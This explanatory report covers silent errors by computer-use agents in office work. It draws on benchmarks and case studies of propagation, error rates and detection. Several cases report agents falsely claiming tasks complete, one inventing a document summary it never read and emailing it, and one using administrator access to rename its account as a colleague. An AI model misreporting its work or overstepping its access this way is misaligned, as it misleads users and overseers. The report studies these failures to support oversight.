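# Overseeing computer-use agents in office work: how to catch errors that spread unnoticed

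## What is a computer-use agent, and when is an office error silent?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software as a person would, through the screen, keyboard, mouse and files. Told to "enter this week's supplier invoices", it opens the mail program, reads the attachments, types the amounts into the accounting system and reports that it has finished. Sometimes the result is wrong but looks exactly like a correct one, and colleagues and other programs then build on it. This report covers errors that arise in legitimate work. Attacks on agents, and agents that evade oversight on purpose, are separate problems with their own literature.

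A computer-use agent operates software itself, choosing each action from what is on the screen at that moment. It can type a supplier's total directly into the ledger. A chatbot only returns text for a person to act on, so a wrong total stays in the chat window until somebody copies it out. A script used in robotic process automation can also enter the total itself, but it repeats the same clicks in the same order every time. Because an agent chooses its actions as it goes, it can cope with a moved button or an unfamiliar invoice layout, but it can also get around an obstacle that should have stopped it.

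By late 2026 such agents are ordinary commercial products. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, listed the office tasks OpenAI intended it for: filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, and working in spreadsheets and the reporting tool Power BI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model can work in everyday applications even where they lack an API, the interface through which programs normally exchange data. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), Copilot Cowork sends email, schedules meetings and builds spreadsheets. Some vendors sell agents specifically for finance work. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, reported on agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders, execute payments and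 reconcile transactions. All of these are vendors' accounts of what their products can do, and they don't establish how often the products do it correctly.

### The loop

The two leading developers' guides, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, set out nearly the same procedure. A program called the harness stands between the AI model and the machine, and the work goes round in a loop:

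1. The harness captures the screen, or reads a file, and sends it to the model along with the task and the history so far.
2. The model chooses an action from a short menu: click at a given point, type some text, press a key, scroll, wait. Anthropic's current menu has 17 entries.
3. The harness performs the action on the machine.
4. The harness sends back a new screenshot, and the model chooses again.
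5. When the model replies in plain text and requests no further action, the loop ends, and the user receives that text as the result.

The fifth step doesn't test the work, though a developer can add a test. In Anthropic's sample code, the line that ends the loop carries the comment "No more tool use; task complete", so the task counts as complete when the model makes no further tool request. A run can also end by reaching a limit on the number of steps. *CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that run on local machines, found that the two dominant kinds of failure in nearly every setting were "premature false success", in which the agent declares an unfinished task complete, and repeating actions without making progress.

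The second and fourth steps have gaps too. Agents typically receive one screenshot every three to five seconds and nothing in between (Li and Shi, 2026, *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*), so a warning that appears and fades between two screenshots never reaches the model. Each screenshot also shows only the part of a workbook or database that is on display. The model may not use what it does receive. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after every step.

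Many agents also run commands or write short scripts when that is quicker than clicking. The feedback is then text, often with a code that marks success or failure. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes this feedback as cleaner than a screenshot, but the actions as more consequential and harder to reverse. Text feedback is not always clean, though. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent's command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything. At step 2, the agent took the empty reply for success, and it went on to build a website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23.

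### One bill, four records

In an invented but ordinary case, an electricity supplier emails a bill for £3,140. The digits are small in the agent's screenshot, and the agent misreads the amount as £3,740.

The agent posts £3,740 to the ledger, once as an expense and once as a debt to the supplier. The two entries agree, so the books balance. On Friday another program puts the debts now due into a payment file, the list of transfers for the bank to make. The file's total matches the ledger's because the file was made from the ledger. The bank pays the supplier £600 too much. At the end of the month, a forecast spreadsheet multiplies the latest electricity cost by twelve. Because of the one wrong digit, it forecasts £44,880 for the year instead of £37,680, which is £7,200 too high.

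No program has shown a warning. Electricity bills vary from month to month and rarely have a purchase order to check them against, so an extra £600 doesn't stand out. The supplier might mention the overpayment or just leave a credit on the account. Meanwhile, the error in the forecast could spread to a fifth document. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) mentions finance teams that have the agent pull forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board.

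The £3,740 in the ledger is a *silent error*, a wrong result that looks like a normal completion and triggers no warning. It was still detectable, because the correct figure was in the PDF all along. It is also a *consequential error*, one that would change a payment, decision, disclosure or record someone relies on. An error can be one without being the other. If the agent had left out the supplier's account number, the error would have been consequential but not silent, because the bank would have rejected the payment. A typo such as "electricty" in the description field would have been silent but harmless.

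*Propagation* is the spread of an error as later steps, documents or people use the wrong result. In the electricity case, every stage after the first does its job correctly on a wrong input. Comparing the payment file with the ledger finds nothing because both figures come from the same misreading. Only a comparison with something the agent did not write, such as the PDF, the meter or the supplier's statement, can reveal the error.

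A single run can produce both an obvious error and a silent one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code and then start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Anyone would notice that the server never started, but the false name in the user directory raised no alarm and was still there when the run ended.

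Agents often seem to fail silently. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on question-answering tasks. An agent, tool or checking program flagged that something had gone wrong in only 31% of the runs. In 72%, the record of the run contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model read and labelled the runs, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

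Errors can also go unnoticed for many steps within a run. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, traced 619 failed runs by six agents back to the step that caused each failure. About 78% of the errors surfaced three or more steps later, with a median gap of 17 steps. In one run, the AI model Kimi-K3 was told to place a user's usual salad order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, kept going, and reported success at step 43. Typical root causes were ordinary office mistakes, such as using records from the wrong year or entering a misread quantity in an order. Hu and colleagues built their tasks by chaining smaller ones so that the output of one fed the next, and kept the chains in which a wrong value tended to have later effects, so errors may spread less in looser office work. However, the gap can't be measured for the most silent errors, which never surfaced before the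 run ended.

### Four moments to intervene

People can step in before an action, during the run, when the agent delivers its result, or later.

The usual check before an action is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow it. Microsoft says users of Copilot Cowork approve each action. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask less often. The agent should do all the safe work it can and pause immediately before a step that creates outside risk, such as sending a message, deleting data or confirming a payment. Typing a number into the company's own ledger is not on OpenAI's list of actions that always need confirmation. In the electricity case, the first prompt would therefore come at the payment and show a plausible sum going to the correct supplier. The person approving it would see the error but have no way to recognise it. Batched actions are another risk, because models can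 now return several at once and finish a multistep operation in a single turn. Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to place it before each action in the batch.

During the run, a person can follow the agent's steps and stop the work. The steps appear in the trace, a record that shows the user the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots. The agent can also ask the person for input. The Payouts.com agents that Bacudo described do this when a decision falls outside preset limits, though a limit on amounts would have to be very tight to stop an electricity bill of £3,740. OpenAI offers automated review of actions that may be unsafe or unauthorised, but the misreading was neither.

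On delivery, someone reviews the finished work and accepts it or sends it back. Accrual, which sells an agent to accounting firms, uses both this moment and the first. Its agent proposes a plan, seeks approval, and later returns the completed work for review, according to *Accrual launches Arc AI agent platform for accountants* (Bacudo, 2026). Some evidence supports reading the finished work itself. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on eight weeks of silent failures in one working agent system. The system had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks, but none of them prevented a new kind of incident, and the best detector was a human reading the output. That is one system, and reading is slow, but a bookkeeper who compares the PDF with the ledger on delivery can still fix the error by retyping one number.

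Here, "later" means during a monthly reconciliation (comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference), during an audit, or when the supplier calls. By then there is more evidence to work with, but less of the damage can be easily undone. Restoring an old copy of the forecast is easy, but the £600 has left the bank, and fixing the error takes a refund, a correcting entry in the ledger and a message to everyone who used the forecast.

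### How small error rates add up

Long tasks make an error somewhere likely even when each step is very reliable. Suppose every step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A given step goes right with probability 1 − *e*, all *n* steps go right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in 100 steps is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Wang and colleagues note that this chance passes one half at step 69. Hu and colleagues report that the typical task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents on desktop work, takes more than 300 actions. At 300 steps, the same 1% error rate gives a 95% chance of at least one error. To bring that chance down to 5%, an agent could err only about once in 5,850 steps. The formula counts every kind of error, from a misspelt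 description to a misread total, so it doesn't directly estimate harm.

Real errors are often not independent. In reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analysed, a step went wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% of the time after a correct one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect called self-conditioning, in which mistakes in a model's history make later ones more likely. A manual review of failed runs found a similar pattern in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks, though deciding which steps count as mistakes in such tasks takes some judgement.

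For a given average error rate, clustering makes the 63% too high. For example, an agent might handle batches of 100 invoices and misread the decimal comma that one foreign supplier uses. If one batch in a hundred comes entirely from that supplier, every amount in it is wrong, while every amount in the other 99 batches is right. The average error rate is still 1%, but only 1% of batches contain an error. The formula would not predict a batch in which every amount is wrong. When errors are dependent, the formula is exact only if *e* is the error rate at a step with no mistakes before it, and that rate stays constant through the run. A reviewer can discover the problem by opening any one invoice in the bad batch, whereas a spot check will usually miss a single misread digit among 100 correct entries.

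The formula also leaves out recovery. Wang and colleagues add it with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. They suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If nobody notices the errors, about one run in ten avoids failure over 100 steps. If an error has a 25% chance of being detected and repaired at each step, about six in ten do. Errors enter at the same 3% rate in both cases, so the difference comes from repair. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. In the electricity example, the error becomes irreversible when the bank executes the payment file, and the repair rate depends on whether anyone opens the PDF before Friday.

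## How often do agents get office work wrong?

The 1% and 3% error rates used so far were assumptions. Measured rates come mostly from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models and score the same way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, presents one of the hardest benchmarks for computer-use agents, with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

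In one workflow the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow the policy in a tutorial PDF, pick the right amount out of cluttered receipts, match it against email and a bank account, and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent should ask before it submits. (A second AI model plays the user and knows only what the task's designers have told it.)

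When the agent stops, grading programs compare the final state of the files and websites with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The lab computes two scores. The full-completion score, which it calls binary, is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass, so an agent that passes half the checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 50% and a full-completion score of zero. In June 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%.

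### Full completion and partial credit

In September OpenAI announced a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The corresponding figure from June is the partial score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% full-completion rate. Even the two partial scores are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark, ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best result at any setting of reasoning effort. Its launch table gives no full-completion figure. On the same subset, the table lists 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

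Full-completion figures exist for recent models, but they are hard to interpret. Vellum, an AI software company, cites Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5.1 as 41.7% full completion and a 77.9% partial score. As OpenAI points out, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. The model also scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Snorkel AI, which helped build *OSWorld 2.0*, lists Claude Opus 5 twice at every effort setting on its leaderboard for the benchmark. At maximum effort, one entry shows 44.3% full completion and the other 31.4%. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the double entries, but they may reflect differences in tasks and grading between the June and August releases, which Steel.dev, an unofficial tracker, warns about. Given these uncertainties, the best agents tested by autumn 2026 seem to complete between 30% and 45% of these workflows.

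There is no way to convert one score into the other. On Steel.dev's list, an agent from the company Simular has a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (73.0% against 66.9%) but completes fewer tasks (28.3% against 32.0%). Taken together, though, the two scores show how close the failures came. A completed task earns 100%. So if *F* is the full-completion rate and *P* the partial score, the tasks an agent did not complete earned on average

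(*P* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

| Model | Source of the scores | Partial score | Full completion | Average credit on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, via Vellum | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

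The runs differ in tasks and grading, so the last column is rough, but it suggests that stronger models fail by smaller margins. Those smaller failures can be harder for a reviewer to catch. An expense claim with half its fields empty is obviously unfinished, but one with only the amount wrong looks ready to pay.

Scores on other benchmarks can be confusing in the same way. Agents' Last Exam has more than a thousand tasks from 55 professional fields, and its graders compare an agent's output with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on it, while Snorkel AI lists the same model at 34.2%, which it calls a pass rate. The most likely explanation is again that the higher score includes partial credit and the lower one counts only fully completed tasks, though the two companies may also have used different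 tasks or settings.

The June results also contradict the independence assumption. If each of a task's 27 checkpoints passed with probability 0.548, regardless of the others, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.548^27, or about one in 11 million. Opus 4.8 passed all of them in one task out of five, so its errors must be heavily concentrated in the other tasks, with some going much worse than average.

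The clustering is partly due to task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes, so it still fails about one task in six. XLANG Lab found that in the long tasks, agents dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Clicking and coding were seldom the problem.

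### What repeated editing does to a document

An agent can complete a task and still damage other parts of the file. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage over long series of edits. They tested 19 AI models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In most tests, the model edited text directly rather than operating software, so these tests cover only one part of a computer-use agent's job.

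Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing thousands of those is expensive. Laban and colleagues got round this by using edits that can be reversed. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The test runs like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
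2. In a fresh session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. A perfect model would have reproduced it, so any difference in content is damage.
4. The model carries on from its own output with another reversible pair, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

Each pair is a round trip of two interactions, and ten round trips make a series of 20. The score after *k* interactions is the similarity between the original document *s* and the version *ŝ* that comes back after *k*/2 round trips:

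RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub>)

It runs from 0 to 1, and Laban and colleagues report it as a percentage.

Each field has its own similarity function. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot, even though only one character differs. General-purpose similarity measures were much worse at distinguishing such changes. Even an AI judge's scores captured at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

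The documents were real ones from the web, typically a few pages long, and the model also received related files that it didn't need. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 96.8% after two interactions and 80.9% after 20. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models had lost about half on average. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most of the models reached it.

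It is tempting to treat the first score as a constant rate of loss. If each round trip preserves 96.8% of what it receives, ten of them preserve 0.968^10, or about 72%. The measured figure was 80.9%. For the other two leading models the gap is wider:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
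| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost between two and three and a half points in each of the first six round trips, close to what a constant rate predicts. Then the losses shrank, and the last round trip caused no measurable loss. One likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. If four documents in five always survived intact and the fifth lost 16% of its remaining content on every round trip, the average would be 96.8% after one round trip, as measured, and about 83% after ten, because the fragile document would have little left to lose. Repeated edits may also slow the losses. Most sets of documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips reused earlier ones, and an edit can't destroy the same detail twice. But the losses continued in a longer test, where GPT-5.4 was below 60% after 100 interactions and models were still making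 new mistakes on edits they had done before.

Most of the damage comes in large drops, which the averages hide. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures account for about 80% of all the loss, and most of the other round trips leave the document nearly perfect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of the series had a critical failure in the first round trip and 38.1% had had one by the tenth. (A constant 6.5% chance per round trip would have given 49%.) A user could therefore check the first few edits, find nothing wrong, and lose a tenth of the document or more in the next one. A model's early average score is also a poor guide to its later ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two interactions, but 48.3% and 64.1% at the end. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones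 mostly left it in place but introduced errors into it, which are harder to spot.

Office conditions could make things worse. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) but 59.9% of documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code, all four did worse, by about six points on average and three for GPT-5.4. Code can change one line without touching the rest, but the models still rewrote many files directly instead of using code, and they had two to five times as much text to read.

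Round trips can also miss errors. If a model files a taxi fare under "software" when it splits the ledger, the merge by date can put the entry back in its proper place, and the score may show no loss even though the category totals would have been wrong. So the scores measure how well the document is preserved more than whether the edit was correct.

After the paper drew attention, Microsoft, its publisher, clarified in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test, not a measure of task success. Microsoft added that the test used a simplified set of tools with little or no human checking between steps, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification loops and software made for the particular kind of file. These are fair limits on what the 25% means, but Microsoft offers no measurements of how much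 such safeguards help, and many people will want to let agents work without checking every step. Model progress is a better reason to treat the numbers as dated. Later models probably do better, since the newest OpenAI model in the test came out in March 2026 and the score of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the preceding 16 months.

### Workbooks and formatted files

DELEGATE-52 uses plain text, but much office work is done in workbooks where cells depend on one another. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on 321 business tasks in such files. Finance experts built complete, correct workbooks from company filings and other financial data, then removed parts or planted errors. The agent had to restore the missing parts or find the errors. The average task involves 12 worksheets and changes to nearly 600 cells.

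The results are again scored by cell and by task. The cell score is the average share of target cells, those that need changing, whose values end up right. The task score is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right, including cells the agent should have left alone. In financial modelling, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of target cells right but only 34% of tasks. It had the highest overall task score, 34.9%.

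A financial modelling task has about 1,160 target cells on average, so a 10% shortfall means about 120 wrong values in a typical workbook. These may not all be separate mistakes, because the scoring compares calculated values, and one wrong growth rate in an early column changes every later figure that depends on it. Such an error spreads within a single file, and a reviewer who finds the wrong growth rate can correct all the affected figures at once.

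For agents, the hard part is finding the error. In the debugging tasks, where the instructions don't reveal what kind of error is present or where it is, Opus 4.6 had the best result, fully repairing 12% of the workbooks. Across the benchmark, the most common causes of failure were looking at too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells. On a sample of 30 tasks, commercial add-ins such as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel did not outperform the models in the researchers' own set-up.

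Those AI models are several generations old, but building a financial model remains difficult for newer ones. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks of that kind. The best pass rate is 15.8%, by OpenAI's Astra in the company's coding tool Codex. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so this doesn't mean that agents have become worse at spreadsheets.

Word files, slides and PDFs also have hidden structure, such as heading levels, styles and links between parts. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep it intact. Its 210 tasks range from making a single edit to producing one document from several. After each task, a program checks that the finished file contains the requested text, that its structure still works (for instance, that formulas still calculate), and that specified parts outside the task are unchanged. A person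 reviewed 128 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 122.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance on each file format, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Success rates fell quickly as workflows grew longer, and were close to zero on the most complex Excel tasks. One recurring failure was destructive editing, Jiang and colleagues' term for flattening structured content into plain text or breaking formulas and tables. For example, if an agent replaces a formula with its current result, the total is correct at first but doesn't update when somebody later changes an input.

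DocOps also gives some support to Microsoft's point about simple tools. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document commands, 52.4% with a command line, and 64.8% in Codex without the extra guidance. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its software, and an office that uses the same model in a different product may get quite different results. Even the best of these set-ups failed about a third of the tasks, which used compact documents that Jiang and colleagues made for the test.

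### From a success rate to a rate of silent errors

None of these scores is a rate of silent errors, and working one out requires a number that the benchmarks rarely report. Let *S* be the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, and *q* the share of its failures that look like normal completions. The rate of silently failed tasks is then

(1 − *S*) × *q*

Two hypothetical agents each complete 60 out of 100 tasks, a success rate of 60%. The first reports a problem in 35 of its 40 failures, so its user receives 65 apparently finished results, of which 5 (about 8%) are wrong. The second reports a problem in only 5 of its failures, so its user receives 95 apparently finished results, of which 35 (37%) are wrong. If the developer then updates the first agent so that it completes 70 tasks but reports a problem in only 10 of the other 30, its success rate rises by ten points, but its silent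 failures increase from 5 to 20.

For Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, *S* is 0.417, so silent failures could make up between 0% and 58% of tasks. The partial scores don't narrow this range much. In XLANG Lab's analysis of agent behaviour, between half and two thirds of each model's runs earned some credit without completing the task. Those runs can include silent failures, such as an agent submitting the wrong amount and declaring itself finished, as well as failures that aren't silent, such as an agent still working when it reached the 500-step limit.

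Evidence on *q* itself is limited. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest about 69%, but most were not desktop work. Developers tend to publish comparisons between models rather than rates. Anthropic, for example, reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. False completion claims are the right thing to measure, but an office would need to know their rate on tasks like its own to judge how many finished-looking results to distrust.

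Success rates also don't measure how much an error matters. Suppose an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets everything right except the amount. Its partial score is 96%, even though the claim will pay out the wrong sum. A full-completion score can instead overstate a minor error, because it counts a missing attachment as a failure just as it does a wrong payment.

Error rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are difficult for current models, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Most of an office's invoices are shorter and more regular than anything in OSWorld 2.0, so an agent will get a larger share of them right. But an office may process thousands of invoices a month, so even a low error rate can produce wrong entries every month.

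Finally, a task marked as completed can still contain errors, because a grading program detects only the errors its designers thought to check for. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the stops along the way, an agent can earn full credit for a driving route. The lab searched for such loopholes and closed those it found. It also checked some of the tasks for side effects. In one, an agent asked to upload a software project to a shared site could succeed but expose a secret access key in one of the files. The lab scores side effects separately from completion, so a run that leaks a key can still count as a completed task.

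## Why do some agent errors go unnoticed?

Hu and colleagues recorded an error similar to the misread digit in the electricity example. In one of their test runs, an openly available agent called EvoCUA-32B had to order trophies for an office awards ceremony. Its source document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. Nine is a normal number of trophies, so the order didn't look wrong.

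Misread details of this kind were the root cause of only 5.8% of the 619 failures in the study. Other errors go unnoticed for different reasons, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

### Values the agent never read

In another run, the user asked GPT-5.5 to open a project document called Team Morale, summarise it, and email the summary to a colleague named Toby for sign-off. The agent never opened the document. It invented a specific work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, and sent them in an email that looked like an ordinary project summary. Toby would have to open the document himself to discover the error, and the summary was meant to save him that work.

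Hu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to check the outcome after every step and never assume that an action had worked. The instruction could not help much here because every action the agent took did work. It opened the mail program, typed the text and sent it. But it never opened the document, and no screenshot shows a missing step. A reviewer could still find the error by looking for that step in the trace. Across the study, 9.1% of failures began with the agent stating facts for which the run contained no evidence.

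An invented result can also start with a fault in ordinary software. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a nightly job that sent about 290 notes to an AI model and then had the model look for themes across the results. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. A malformed character in one of the notes broke a request to the model, which produced an error message instead of a result.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the same channel as the results, so the program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a finding.
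3. The model received these error messages in place of findings, and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. The system sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

A simple program could have found the error message after step 2 by searching for the word "Error". After step 3, only fluent text remained, and the user needed to know something about Hugging Face to doubt it. There was no crisis, and the most important repair was a tiny code change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

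### The right action on the wrong record

One task in the recovery study asked for the wage on the most recent W-2, the form on which a US employer reports an employee's annual pay. EvoCUA-32B reached a page listing the 2024 and 2023 tax returns, opened the 2023 return, and never got back to the 2024 wage.

If an agent takes a wage from the 2023 tax return when the task calls for a different year, but copies it correctly, a reviewer who compares the answer with the agent's screenshot will find that they match. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the year as well as the number, and ideally would find the right return independently. Hu and colleagues attribute 8.1% of failures to errors of scope, where the agent works on the wrong period, records or objects.

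An agent can also do the work in the wrong program. The AI model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It created five events in the computer's own calendar program instead. The job looked finished on that screen, but the shared calendar was empty and nobody had received an invitation.

### Tools that return partial, wrong or stale data

Agents often get their data through other programs, which can leave things out without reporting an error. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of software that connects AI agents to scientific databases. A request passes through a wrapper, a small program that translates between the agent and the database's API, and then through the API. Either can drop information on the way back. For example, the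 website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, gives the probabilities that a peptide is active against microbes and that it damages red blood cells. The API leaves out both. An agent that looks up a peptide receives a valid record with no sign that anything is missing.

To find cases like this, Singh and colleagues had an AI model compare the tools' documentation with their APIs and wrappers and suggest likely faults. An agent then ran queries to expose each fault, and two of the researchers reviewed 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand. They confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might have been cut short.

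The 198 cases came from a search for suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it as one. Biology databases are very different from accounts payable, but an accounting export that stops at 1,000 rows would cause the same problem. The exported rows would add up correctly, but the total would be too low because the remaining rows were missing.

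A tool can also return a complete answer that is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested how agents handle such errors in nine e-commerce workflows already in commercial use. In their example, a customer mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profile tool should return "local sports" as the customer's interest but returns "blockchain", and the agent must decide whether to trust that answer.

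The test replays a recorded workflow up to a chosen point, where the history contains either the correct value, a plausible wrong one, or an explicit failure such as an error message. The agent then continues on its own for up to 25 steps. Every agent starts with the same history apart from that value, so any difference between the three conditions comes from it. Zhang and colleagues built 167 sets of these three versions and ran them on ten AI models.

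| What the history contains | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model | Problem noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6% to 82.7% | n/a |
| Wrong value, no warning | 27.7% to 40.3% | 20.8% to 33.6% |
| Explicit failure | 50.7% to 56.4% | 46.8% to 59.4% |

Agents complete the task about 21 percentage points more often on average when they get an error message than when a tool fails without warning. They lack the correct value in both cases, so much of the harm comes from the missing warning. An agent counted as noticing a problem only if it identified the anomaly and acted on it. The most useful action was calling the source tool again. Agents that noticed a problem and did this succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't call again. Some agents obtained usable evidence and then discarded it. One reconstructed the right timestamps, but then redefined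 the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of cases. They noticed 26% of the cases where the tool had substituted a similar but incorrect entity, the closest equivalent to posting an invoice to the wrong customer. They noticed only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, "blockchain" looks odd to someone who knows what the customer watches.

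Another experiment added a step in which the model had to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. The three models tested noticed more errors and called the source again more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

These results may be optimistic for some office systems, because the test environment held a correct value for the agent to retrieve. If an exchange-rate table is out of date, a second request returns the same old rate. Zhang and colleagues list stale values among their error types but did not test any, because recognising one requires evidence of its age, which the agent didn't have. A reviewer has the same difficulty with an undated figure.

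*When Errors Become Narratives* includes a case of stale information. The system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The model treated the old alert as a current task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

### Damage outside the requested change

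Reviewers naturally look at the part of a document that was supposed to change and give less attention to damage elsewhere. Yet in tests by Laban and colleagues, leading models lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 interactions.

The damage can also be in a different file. In the production system, after handling an alert, an agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, apparently mistaking it for a notes file. The surrounding software started a monitoring routine if that file contained any text. In this routine, the model answers with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention, but another program removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user's messages received no reply for 13 hours.

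The agent had done the task, and its note was true. A list of every file changed during the run would have included HEARTBEAT.md, but a reviewer would have needed to know what the file was for to see the problem. Office files can have hidden uses too. A note typed into a spare column of a workbook could end up in a database if another program imports that column overnight. The operator of the production system blocked the agent from writing to files with special functions, which doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising them.

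### Reports of success that aren't true

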